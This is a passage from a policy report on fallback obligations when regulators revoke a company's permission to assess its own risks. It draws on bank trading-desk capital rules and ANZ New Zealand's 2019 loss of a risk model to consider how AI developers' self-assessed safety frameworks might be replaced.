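# Fallback obligations when an AI developer loses permission to assess its own risks

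## What replaces a developer's own risk assessment

Regulators in many industries let a company judge the risk of its own products, then set its obligations based on that judgement. Banks estimate how much they could lose on their trades. Aircraft makers employ engineers who check parts of the company's work for the aviation authority, and drug makers run the trials that regulators use to make their decisions. There are strong practical reasons for this, since a company knows its product better than officials do and can hire more experts. But the company usually benefits from a low risk estimate, so regulators keep the power to stop relying on its judgement. When they do, another rule must replace it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now assess the dangers of their own models in a similar way, and lawmakers have begun to ask what should happen when officials no longer trust the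 results.

Banking has the clearest example of such a fallback. A bank must fund part of its business with its shareholders' money, which regulators call capital, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. The riskier the business, the more capital the bank needs. The regulator publishes a fixed formula for calculating that amount, called the *standardised approach*. With its supervisor's approval, a bank may instead use an *internal model*, its own statistical model of possible losses, which often produces a lower figure. If the supervisor later finds the model unreliable, it withdraws the approval and the bank goes back to the formula.

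A *self-assessment permission* is a regulator's acceptance of a company's own risk assessment as the basis for the company's obligations. *Revocation* is the withdrawal of that permission, in whole or for one model, product or activity. The *fallback* is the set of obligations that then apply. Banking rules publish the fallback in advance, so a bank can work out what losing permission to use its model would cost, and the supervisor doesn't have to devise new requirements at the time of revocation.

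### How far AI developers assess themselves

Developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Several large developers have written safety frameworks, company policies that commit them to test new models for dangerous abilities and to tighten safeguards when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a specified level of dangerous ability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish such a framework, according to the legislative digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, developers of the most powerful models commit to write a similar framework, use it to assess severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office.

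A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use an internal model, which can lower its capital requirement, and the supervisor can withdraw that permission. AI developers have no equivalent permission to lose. A company's own framework is a promise, and the framework California requires is a duty. A regulator can punish a developer for assessing its risks badly, but lifting the duty would only free the developer from work. There is also no standard formula for the danger of an AI model that could replace the developer's own figure.

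### Proposals to approve models before release

The idea that someone other than the developer should make the final decision entered AI policy through licensing proposals. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and that models spread quickly. They proposed that the results of a risk assessment should determine whether and how a developer releases a model, with options ranging from unrestricted release to no release. New information after release would reopen the assessment. To enforce this, they considered options including a supervisory authority that could punish breaches and a licence for releasing, or even developing, a frontier model.

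*Certified Safe* (2024) later set out a more detailed scheme called *approval regulation*, under which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The scheme borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would monitor the run and list the requirements for lawful release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. A model that passed would receive a card setting out the conditions of its release, along with safety duties that continue afterwards.

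The same work draws on the history of American drug law. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill's laboratory cleared a liquid form of the strep drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained a poison found in antifreeze. More than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

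There is a serious argument against making the fallback a detailed rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin with broad principles and let developers work out how to meet them, under close supervision. The paper assumes that officials have limited expertise and access to information, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. It recommends supervision because it also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. If these assumptions are right, a regulator that relied on the developer because it could not write a detailed rule will be no better able to write one when it revokes the developer's permission.

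*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three versions of the approval idea now before Congress. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, relies on licensed private verifiers and contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law. As described there, they also differ from the banking sequence, because outside testing or verification would be required from the start and no developer would earn the right to do without it.

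Another proposal borrows from a different part of banking regulation. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to obtain a public charter modeled on those of national banks, with reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter permits a company to operate but does not determine whose estimate of risk counts. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill.

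As of early December 2026, no US law gives an AI developer the kind of revocable permission, with a named fallback, that banks have, and no AI law elsewhere appears to. California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, is one of two measures that could be mistaken for such a law. It creates a status that the state can take away, but the status belongs to the auditor. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must write procedures for designating "independent verification organizations" and for suspending or terminating the designation on grounds such as misrepresentation or conflicts of interest. The statute requires no developer to hire one. An earlier version was stronger, and in 2025 the law firm Pillsbury advised clients to consider whether certification might give developers a defence in court. Under the enacted text, an audit is only relevant evidence.

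The other measure is federal practice. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes that passage and argues that the administration's conduct amounts to a licensing regime anyway. Hashim and colleagues likewise regard the MONITOR Act as putting the administration's current approach into law. The description may well be fair, but a developer under an unwritten regime cannot look up what follows a refusal, whereas the banking arrangement works mostly because banks know the fallback in advance.

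This could change quickly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, and that it is still unclear what form their effort on AI will take.

### Four kinds of fallback

A regulator that stops relying on a company's assessment can replace it with four kinds of rule, alone or in combination. Each depends on something that must already exist.

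A *conservative default tier* is a fixed, cautious risk class that applies to a model regardless of the developer's own assessment. The bank formula works on this principle. A default tier needs a rule that officials can apply without the developer's help, and AI law has only the beginnings of one. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*, the FRONTIER Act would count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but *Certified Safe* lists among its main difficulties that a computation threshold may fail to filter out safe models. The threshold also decides only which models the law covers. A working default tier would have to specify the safeguards required for models in that tier as well.

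Where no usable default exists, a body independent of the developer can assess the risks instead. This *third-party assessment* can come from a government agency or a private auditor, and it needs assessors who are competent, independent and available. The supply of such assessors is a problem. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report, while California has another year after that to decide who qualifies as one. A second new state law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Independence is also a concern because the developer normally pays the assessor. SB 813 lets a verifier accept market rates from the company it examines, provided that no payment depends on the result.

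The bluntest option is a *deployment hold*, an order or rule that blocks a model's release or takes a released model out of use. It requires both the legal power and the technical means to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill still in committee, would provide both. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. People disagree about how freely officials should be able to use such a power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than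 $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

*Added safeguards* leave the model in use under tighter conditions. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of further training that makes a model more likely to avoid risky instructions. A developer might also restrict access or monitor usage more closely. This is the mildest fallback and probably the one regulators would use most often, but it depends on effective safeguards, and Schuett and colleagues described many safety practices as still nascent in 2024. Adding safeguards is also a poor response when the regulator doubts the safeguards themselves.

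A law that supplies only some of these fallbacks will push regulators towards those. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, an official with doubts about a model would have the strongest remedy but few of the milder ones.

### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to a bank, an aircraft maker and an AI developer.

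1. What replaces the permission? The answer is one or more of the four fallbacks. It matters whether a rule names the fallback in advance or an official picks it afterwards.
2. How large is the jump? A *cliff effect* is a sudden large rise in obligations caused by a small change in status. Suppose a bank's model puts its capital requirement at $60 million and the formula puts it at $100 million. On revocation the requirement rises by two thirds, although the bank holds exactly the same trades as the day before.
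3. What happens to products already in use? The fallback may cover only new products, or it may reach back to those that customers already have.
4. How much time does the company get? The *transition period* runs from revocation to the day the fallback applies in full.
5. How does the company regain the permission? The *return path* is the set of conditions on which it does so, such as a repaired model or a run of clean inspections.

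How much stricter the fallback is than self-assessment affects whether regulators revoke permission at all. A regulator who knows that revocation would cripple a company, or deprive the public of something it needs, has a reason to leave the permission in place even when the company no longer deserves it. Companies can see this too. But if the fallback is very mild, a company loses little when its permission is revoked, so it has little reason to keep its assessments honest.

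### Why a model already in use is the hard case

Before release, a regulator that distrusts an assessment can make the developer wait, which mostly hurts the developer. After release, withdrawing the model harms customers who have built it into their work and did nothing wrong.

Recalling an AI model can be physically easier than recalling a drug. In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the sulfanilamide mixture, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off centrally. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, ordering the developer to recall it would not remove the copies on other people's machines.

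A partial restriction can also become a total one if the developer cannot apply it selectively. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office.

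A bank that spends a few extra months with too little capital does harm only if heavy losses arrive in those months, so its supervisor can usually wait. But a model that might help someone attack a computer network is a danger whenever people can use it, including during a transition. The regulator has to choose between leaving a suspected danger in use and cutting users off without warning. It may face this choice even if the developer hasn't changed the model, because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, new techniques can change a model's risk after its release.

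### What the precedents can show

No AI law resembles the banking rules, so the evidence has to come from precedents and similar cases. In seven of the eight cases here, a company's own assessment carried weight, and an authority or the company's own rules replaced it or prepared to. The other was chosen for the severity of its sanction. Five cases come from outside AI: the rules for bank trading desks, a New Zealand bank's loss of one risk model, Boeing's loss of the right to certify its own aircraft, drug makers whose test data the regulator stops trusting, and exclusion from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Exclusion is a penalty for misconduct and has little to do with self-assessment, but it helps show what regulators do when the only sanction is ruinous. The remaining three cases are AI companies' own frameworks, the EU and state laws, and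 the June 2026 suspension.

Cases like these can show how a fallback works in use, including how long it takes to regain permission, who bears the cost, and whether officials back down. They cannot show that AI has an equivalent of the bank formula, which rests on a long record of market prices and losses. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have no comparable record. Eight cases picked as illustrations are also weak evidence of how often revocation works. Any sample would be biased too, because a revocation leaves a public record and a regulator's decision not to revoke often leaves none.

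## Bank trading desks that must return to the standard formula

The rules for bank trading desks set numerical thresholds for when a bank can no longer use its own risk model, and they specify what applies instead. A trading desk is a team of traders that runs one set of positions, for example in foreign exchange or company shares. Market risk is the chance that prices move against those positions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and banking supervisors, writes common standards that national authorities turn into binding rules. The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against trading losses, so the Committee rewrote its market-risk standard in a project called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. It published the new standard in January 2016 and revised it in 2019.

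MAR32, the testing chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, lists the conditions a desk must meet. MAR33, another of the committee's chapters, explains how to calculate a capital requirement from the results.

A supervisor approves a bank's internal model after seeing a year of test results, but each desk must then qualify separately. So a bank may use its model for foreign exchange while its corporate bond desk uses the standardised approach, which multiplies the size of each exposure by a weight the Committee has set. When one desk fails, only that desk's positions move to the standardised approach, and the supervisor can withdraw part of the permission while leaving the rest in place.

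The bank also calculates the standardised figure for every approved desk, because MAR33 uses it to work out a surcharge described below. On the day a desk fails, the bank switches to a figure it already has. This makes immediate revocation practical, though the bank has to run two systems all year.

### The tests that send a desk back

The simpler of the two desk tests is backtesting, which compares the model's forecasts with actual results. Each day the model estimates the desk's *value at risk*, the loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss counts as an exception. In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions. A desk with more than 12 must use the standardised approach for all its positions. The same applies if it has 30 exceptions at a lower threshold, the loss it should exceed on one day in forty, where an accurate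 model would produce about six.

The bank counts exceptions against two measures of profit and loss. Actual profit and loss includes the day's trading. Hypothetical profit and loss is what the desk would have made or lost had it held yesterday's positions unchanged, valued at today's prices. The bank uses the higher of the two counts. Any day for which the bank cannot produce a figure counts as an exception.

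A model could pass this test and still leave out much of what moves a desk's results. To simplify, risk models may omit some prices or value a product more crudely than the traders' own systems do. The *profit and loss attribution test* checks whether these shortcuts matter by comparing the hypothetical profit and loss for each of the last 250 trading days with the profit and loss that the risk model's valuation engine produces for the same day.

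The test uses two statistics. The Spearman correlation ranks the days from worst to best in each series and measures how closely the two rankings agree. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measures how far apart the two distributions are. The bank finds the share of days at or below each level of profit or loss in both series, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. A value of 0.12 corresponds to a difference of 30 days out of 250. The statistics detect different faults. A model that always showed half the true gain or loss would have a perfect rank correlation, but its distribution would be far too narrow.

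| Zone | Rank correlation | Distance between distributions | What sets the desk's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | the internal model |
| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | the internal model, plus a surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | the standardised approach |

A desk is green only if both statistics are good, and red if either is bad. The Basel text makes the fallback automatic, so no official has to conclude that the bank's model is poor.

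Supervisors have more discretion over the bank-wide model. With up to four exceptions in a year, the bank multiplies its modelled figure by 1.5. The multiplier is 1.70 at five exceptions, rises in steps to 1.92 at nine, and reaches 2.00 at ten. At ten, the supervisor must either apply the higher multiplier or forbid the model. Withdrawal is therefore a human decision, as it was when ANZ New Zealand lost permission to use one of its risk models in 2019.

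The rules also contain a fallback for individual inputs to the model. Some prices come from markets with so little trading that a bank cannot estimate their behaviour reliably. The bank must take these *non-modellable risk factors* out of its main model and set capital for each from a severe stress scenario. If it cannot offer a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. This conservative default works because a trading position often has a maximum loss that is easy to calculate. For example, a bond that the bank owns cannot be worth less than zero.

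### No grace period, and a stricter way back

Banks update each desk's zone every quarter and must reflect the results in their capital "in a timely manner". MAR33 contains no transition period for a desk that enters the red zone. The standard formula applies to the red desk's existing positions as well as new ones. The bank can keep the trades by funding them with more capital, so its customers may not notice the change.

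To regain permission, a desk must reach the green zone of the attribution test and have stayed within the exception limits for the past 12 months. These requirements are stricter than those for keeping permission. A desk with a rank correlation of 0.75 can keep using its model if it already has permission, but cannot regain permission at that level. The difference stops a desk near the threshold from switching between the two methods every quarter.

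Regaining permission to use the model also takes time, because the tests cover the past year. If volatile markets in March cause 13 exceptions, those days stay in the count until the following March. Meanwhile the bank has to keep running the model to show that it has improved, although the model no longer lowers the desk's capital requirement.

The Basel Committee allows one exception. If many banks' accurate models fail at the same time, for instance because a crisis has changed how markets behave, supervisors may let the desks keep using their models, provided the banks update them for the new conditions as quickly as practicable. The Committee reserves this for "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances". Without the exception, an automatic trigger could raise capital requirements across the industry in the middle of a crisis, when banks would find new capital hardest to raise.

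### The cliff in the 2016 rules

The 2016 version of the attribution test had no amber zone, so a desk that failed moved straight to the standardised figure. Banks objected to the size of the resulting change. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, and other industry groups estimated that change using data from 21 banks.

According to ISDA's *FRTB QIS4 Refresh*, market-risk capital would rise to 1.5 times its existing level if every desk passed and to 2.4 times if every desk failed. ISDA's *Market at Risk* (2016) reports that the Committee estimated an average increase of roughly 40%, close to the industry's estimate of 50% if every desk passed.

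Losing every approval under the new rules would multiply capital requirements by 1.6, the ratio of the two estimates (2.4 divided by 1.5). The 2.4 figure is larger because it compares the new formula with the old rules.

Individual desks faced much larger increases. The industry study found that the standardised figure was 2.0 times the modelled figure for credit spreads, 2.9 times for commodities, 3.0 times for interest rates, 4.1 times for equities and 6.2 times for foreign exchange. A foreign exchange desk that failed a test could therefore need up to 6.2 times as much capital.

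These ratios probably overstate the usual jump. They leave out the capital for non-modellable risk factors, which made up 30% of the modelled total in the same study and would raise the capital a desk holds before the switch. They also omit an add-on in the standardised approach, but that was only 6% of the standardised total. The data came from banks that would face the higher charges, through a trade body that was lobbying for changes. The ratios also describe the 2016 rules, before the Committee's 2019 revision. Even so, a jump half that size would be serious for a desk.

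Banks also complained about the attribution test, which was new. Panayiotis Dionysopoulos of ISDA warned that it could "ultimately fail models that are not actually flawed". According to the article, the standard's appendix and glossary described the test inconsistently. If the test is unreliable and failing it multiplies a desk's capital requirement, a desk near the threshold can lose its business case by chance. John Mitchell of Credit Suisse expected more banks to choose the standardised approach from the start and to do less market-making (standing ready to buy and sell) to absorb the extra capital.

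### How the amber zone splits the drop

The Committee added the amber zone in 2019. An amber desk keeps its model, but the bank pays a surcharge:

surcharge = *k* × (*S* − *M*), or zero if *M* is larger than *S*

Here *S* is the standardised figure for all green and amber desks together, and *M* is the modelled figure for the same desks. The factor *k* is half the amber desks' share of standardised capital:

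*k* = 0.5 × (standardised capital of amber desks ÷ standardised capital of green and amber desks)

Suppose a bank has a green desk with a standardised figure of 60 and an amber desk with a standardised figure of 40. For simplicity, assume the combined figure is 100. The model's figure for the two desks together is 50. Then *k* is 0.5 × 40/100, or 0.2, and the surcharge is 0.2 × (100 − 50), or 10. The bank needs 50 + 10, or 60, in capital.

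If the amber desk turns red, it moves to its standardised figure of 40. The model then covers only the green desk, at 30, so the bank needs 70 in capital.

| Status of the second desk | Modelled capital | Surcharge | Standardised capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Amber | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Red | 30 | 0 | 40 | 70 |

Under the 2016 rules, the bank's capital requirement would have risen from 50 to 70 in one step. The amber zone raises it to 60 first, which gives the bank a costly warning while it still has time to repair the model. Crossing the red threshold still raises the requirement, but by half as much.

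The formula doesn't always produce this result, because it uses the gap between *S* and *M* for all the modelled desks, regardless of how much of that gap belongs to the amber desk. Suppose the model gives 12 for the green desk and 38 for the amber desk, which again makes 50. The surcharge is still 10 and the total still 60. If the amber desk then turns red, the requirement falls to 12 plus 40, or 52, so the bank needs less capital under the full fallback than at the halfway stage.

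### When one desk's failure brings down the others

Banks also face a second cutoff, which the amber zone does not soften. To keep using internal models, a bank must get at least 10% of its market-risk capital requirement from desks that qualify for them, and it checks this share every quarter. If the share drops below 10%, the bank must stop using internal models for all its desks, even those that pass every test.

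Suppose a bank has a total requirement of 100. Desk A contributes 8 and desk B contributes 4, both calculated with the model, and all the other desks use the formula. The modelled share is 12%. Desk B then fails, and its requirement rises from 4 to a standardised figure of 10. The total is now 106, and desk A's 8 is only 7.5% of it, below the 10% minimum, so desk A must use the formula too. If its standardised figure is 20, the bank's total rises to 118. Desk B's failure added 6 directly and another 12 by forcing desk A to stop using a model that worked.

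The rule makes sense if it stops banks from modelling only a few desks where the model gives a low number. But it measures the share of modelled desks by capital, so a model that produces low figures makes the 10% harder to reach. Banks with only a few modelled desks are the most likely to fall short, including any bank that has just begun to use models.

### How the output floor limits the total

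The *output floor* in the wider Basel III package also limits how much a bank's total requirement can rise if it loses its models. Once the floor has fully taken effect, a bank's total requirement across all its risks cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. A bank that lost every model at once would have to meet the full standardised total, so its requirement could rise to at most 1/0.725, or about 1.38, times its previous level.

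The floor applies to the bank's total, so a single desk's figure can still rise sixfold. But if the floor already sets the bank's requirement, that requirement may rise by much less. Suppose *T* is 1,000, which puts the floor at 725, and the bank's models and formulas together give 700, so the bank must hold 725. If a desk with a modelled figure of 10 and a standardised figure of 40 then fails, the combined figure rises to 730. The bank's requirement rises by 5, although the desk's rose by 30. If the combined figure had started at 650, the bank's requirement would have stayed at 725.

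The floor protects banks from a ruinous fallback, and it should make supervisors less afraid to let the rule operate. It also weakens the reason to keep a model accurate. If a bank's modelled capital requirement is well below the floor, neither adding a good model on one more desk nor losing a bad one changes the capital it must hold. In 2016 ISDA expected the level of the floor to determine whether internal models were worth the resources they need.

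### The UK proposal and the banks that chose the formula

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has since proposed to delay part of the automatic trigger. The UK's rules for internal models, which take effect on 1 January 2028, already included a one-year monitoring period in which a failed attribution test would not move a desk to the formula. In June 2026, the PRA's *CP9/26* (2026) proposed extending that period to three years, so a failed test would have no automatic effect until 2031.

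During those years banks would still report their test data, and backtesting would still apply. The regulator could also act against a model that caused it significant concern. The PRA proposed waiting because firms had questioned whether the test can tell good models from poor ones in some situations, and it wanted more evidence before settling the thresholds. The standard was first published ten years before the proposal, but the PRA does not yet trust its thresholds of 0.70 and 0.12 enough to let them operate automatically.

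The consultation closed on 18 September 2026. By early December the regulator did not appear to have published a final policy adopting the proposal, so the one-year period remained the rule.

The same consultation addresses the extra capital a bank can need when it uses both methods at once. Under the existing UK rules, the bank adds its modelled capital to the standardised capital of its other desks, with no reduction for hedges between the two groups. Suppose desk X has a standardised figure of 60 and desk Y has 40, but their positions partly offset each other, so the formula gives 70 for both together. If the bank gets approval to model desk X and the model gives 30, the bank still needs 70 in total (30 plus 40), even though desk X's own figure has halved.

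The PRA proposes to charge desk Y only for what it adds to the standardised total, here 70 minus 60, or 10. The bank would then need 30 plus 10, or 40. The PRA wants to help banks adopt models gradually, but the change would also make the fallback less strict, because a desk that returned to the formula would still get credit for hedging the desks that stayed on the model.

These changes respond to low demand for permission to use internal models. The PRA reported that a "surprisingly small number of firms" had planned to use them. PwC's *PRA recalibrates FRTB-IMA* (2026) attributes the reluctance to the economics and operational complexity of getting approval, and notes that the EU has temporarily relaxed parts of its own rules. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) names two banks that opted for the standardised approach, Bank of Montreal and UBS, though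 both thought that regulators might still follow softer US rules.

Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*, reports that market-risk specialists see stronger incentives to use models in the US version of the FRTB than in the UK's. Even with US-inspired reform, risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of models, on a limited number of desks, as Wilkes (2026) reported in November in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*. The PRA estimates that its package will benefit firms by between £1.8 million and £60 million a year. The width of that range suggests that the PRA does not know how many firms will respond.

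Banks that use the formula from the start are not obviously less safe, since the standardised approach typically requires more capital. But the threat of revocation has no effect on a bank that never sought permission. The supervisor also loses a reason to examine how that bank measures its risks, and the formula is less sensitive to those risks than a good model would be. A fallback can therefore fail if it is too attractive compared with the permission, even when it is stricter. If AI developers had to pass expensive tests to earn lighter obligations, some would likewise decide that the tests were not worth the expense and accept the default.

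### Why AI has no such formula

AI regulators have no agreed formula that they could make a developer return to, partly because bank capital covers more kinds of risk than AI safeguards do. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, and a supervisor can require 10% more of it without knowing which trade will go wrong. Filters that block questions about biological weapons, by contrast, do little to stop a model from helping someone break into a computer network, so a default tier of safeguards would have to specify which dangers it covers as well as the level of caution.

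The automatic trigger would be even harder to copy. It depends on 250 outcomes a year for each desk, against which anyone can check the bank's forecasts. A developer that predicts its model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe has no daily outcomes to check that prediction against, and years without a disaster are weak evidence that it was right.

Banks face the same problem when they model *default risk*, the chance that a company whose bonds they hold fails to pay. They must estimate a loss so severe that it should occur only once in a thousand years, and the Basel Committee accepts that nobody can properly backtest such an estimate. Supervisors and banks rely more on stress tests and on checking how much the estimate changes when the assumptions do. They decide together which checks to use, and they must consider events worse than any in the historical record. A supervisor who remains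 unconvinced can refuse approval because the standardised approach then applies to that desk. An AI regulator would have to make the same kind of judgement about almost every severe danger, without a formula to apply if it rejected the developer's assessment.

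## ANZ New Zealand's loss of one risk model in 2019

On 17 May 2019 New Zealand's central bank, which also supervises the country's banks, withdrew ANZ Bank New Zealand's permission to use its own model for one kind of risk and required it to use the standardised approach instead. ANZ, the country's largest bank, had told the central bank 39 days earlier that it had not used the approved model since 2014.

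The Reserve Bank of New Zealand calls this kind of permission an accreditation. The four banks that held one were ANZ, ASB, BNZ and Westpac. All four had modelled their credit risk, the chance that borrowers don't repay, since 2008. ANZ lost its accreditation for *operational risk*, the chance of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as lawsuits.

### How the breach lasted more than four years

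New Zealand relied heavily on bank directors to police their own banks. The regulator had historically not inspected banks on site to check compliance, according to Deloitte's *Section 95* (2019), a review ordered by the Reserve Bank. Instead, directors signed attestations twice a year that their bank had met the conditions of its registration and had working systems to control its risks. Directors could face up to three years in jail for a false or misleading disclosure, according to Vaughan's *RBNZ revokes ANZ NZ's accreditation to model its own capital requirements*.

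In December 2014 ANZ retired its approved operational-risk model without the Reserve Bank's approval. ANZ New Zealand's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance* explains that the bank kept the model's last result and raised it each year in line with the growth of the business. The capital figure therefore did not reflect changes in the quality of the bank's controls. Directors continued to attest that the bank complied.

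Deloitte traced the error to staff who believed that the Reserve Bank had approved the new method. The risk teams had not followed the usual steps to confirm approval, and later staff trusted verbal assurances. Annual audits of the registration conditions and a 2018 internal audit of the capital rules missed the breach. Deloitte found no sign that the bank meant to deceive anyone, but stressed that its work was not a forensic investigation.

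The Reserve Bank had encouraged ANZ to review its attestations and its compliance with the capital rules. ANZ found the problem during that review in April 2019 and notified the Reserve Bank on 8 April.

### What the standardised approach cost

The switch raised ANZ's minimum capital for operational risk by NZ$277 million, to NZ$760 million. That implies an earlier requirement of about NZ$483 million and an increase of 57%, which the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank censures ANZ* (2019) rounded to 60%.

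The increase equalled about 2% of ANZ's existing total capital of NZ$12.46 billion, or roughly two months of profit, since the bank earned NZ$1.8 billion after tax in the year to September 2019. The capital ratios that investors watch fell slightly, by 0.4 percentage points for common equity (shareholders' money) and 0.6 points for total capital.

These ratios fell although ANZ had lost no money. A capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its *risk-weighted assets*, a measure of its business adjusted for risk. The basic minimum for total capital is 8%, so an extra requirement of NZ$277 million counts as about NZ$3.5 billion of extra risk-weighted assets, which lowers the ratio.

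The NZ$277 million is the difference between ANZ's improvised figure and the figure from the regulator's formula. It doesn't measure how far ANZ's figure understated the risk, because nobody had a result from an approved model to compare it with.

The higher requirement applied from March 2019, about seven weeks before the announcement, so ANZ had no transition period. It hardly needed one, because the formula was ready and the bank had enough capital to meet the new figure. The regulator did not backdate the requirement to cover the years since 2014, when the breach went unnoticed.

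Almost everything else stayed in place, including ANZ's registration as a bank and its accreditation to model credit risk, which covered a loan book of more than NZ$130 billion. The bank said the error had not affected its customers.

### Westpac and BNZ kept their models

The Reserve Bank had treated Westpac New Zealand differently eighteen months earlier. In 2017 it made the bank commission an independent review, which found that 17 of Westpac's 35 capital models lacked approval. Westpac had also used 21 other unapproved models since 2008 and had failed to set up the controls that its accreditation required.

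On 15 November 2017 the regulator raised Westpac's minimum capital ratios by two percentage points and gave the bank 18 months to fix the failings or risk losing its accreditation. The minimum for total capital rose from 8% to 10%, not counting the 2.5% buffer that applies to every bank. Westpac also promised to keep its total ratio above 15.1%, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* (2017). The promise was stricter than the new minimum, but Westpac's ratio was already 16.1%, according to interest.co.nz's *'Very disappointed' RBNZ increases Westpac NZ's capital requirements*, so the bank could meet both conditions without raising new money.

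Westpac's add-on came to about NZ$1 billion and lasted two years, according to Good Returns' *Westpac NZ annual profit rises 3%; RBNZ releases it from capital purgatory* (2019). In November 2019, some months after the original deadline, the regulator let Westpac keep its accreditation and removed the add-on from 31 December. Westpac had improved its controls and submitted new credit-risk models for approval. It still had to meet several further requirements, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac successfully completes remediation process* (2019).

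Westpac's temporary add-on was therefore more than three times as large as the increase ANZ faced after revocation. A regulator that leaves a permission in place can still impose a large penalty on the company, and can threaten revocation to get the models repaired.

BNZ's case is closer to ANZ's in size. In November 2019 BNZ disclosed three errors in its capital calculations, which it had found during its own clean-up. The regulator let it keep its operational-risk model but raised the minimum figure the model could produce from NZ$350 million to NZ$600 million. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank increases its supervision of BNZ* (2019) described the increase as a precaution, to last until the repairs were complete. The extra NZ$250 million was nearly as much as ANZ had to find, although BNZ's permission to use its model was not revoked.

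### ANZ's unapproved credit models

After the revocation, the regulator ordered two independent reviews of ANZ. In November 2019 the reviewers found that the bank was using credit models without approval. NZ Herald reported that by April 2020 the count of unapproved models was 17 of the 33 used for wholesale lending (loans to companies, banks and governments). This was almost exactly the proportion found at Westpac.

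The Reserve Bank did not revoke the credit accreditation, and it announced no add-on. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *ANZ capital requirements s95 report completed* (2020), Deputy Governor Geoff Bascand said he was confident that ANZ would resolve the matter. One reason for this response may be that the breach barely affected the bank's capital. Going back to the last approved methods would have reduced ANZ's risk-weighted assets by NZ$47 million, or 0.05%, according to ANZ New Zealand's *ANZB Disclosure Statement for the six months ended 31 March 2020* (2020), so the unapproved models were, if anything, slightly more cautious.

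Revocation would also have cost ANZ far more. NZ Herald reported that ANZ needed slightly more than half as much capital for each $100 of mortgage lending as Kiwibank, a smaller bank on the standardised approach. Returning to that approach could therefore have nearly doubled the capital ANZ needed for its mortgages, if its loans were similar to Kiwibank's. April 2020 was a bad time to consider such an increase because the regulator was postponing higher capital requirements to keep credit available during the pandemic.

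The postponed reforms would reduce this jump in capital requirements. They would raise the risk-weighted assets of banks with internal models to about 90% of the standardised figure, so a bank that lost all its models would see an increase of roughly 11%. Banks would also have to report both figures, so the regulator would know the size of the increase before deciding whether to revoke approval.

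### European rules that begin with a repair plan

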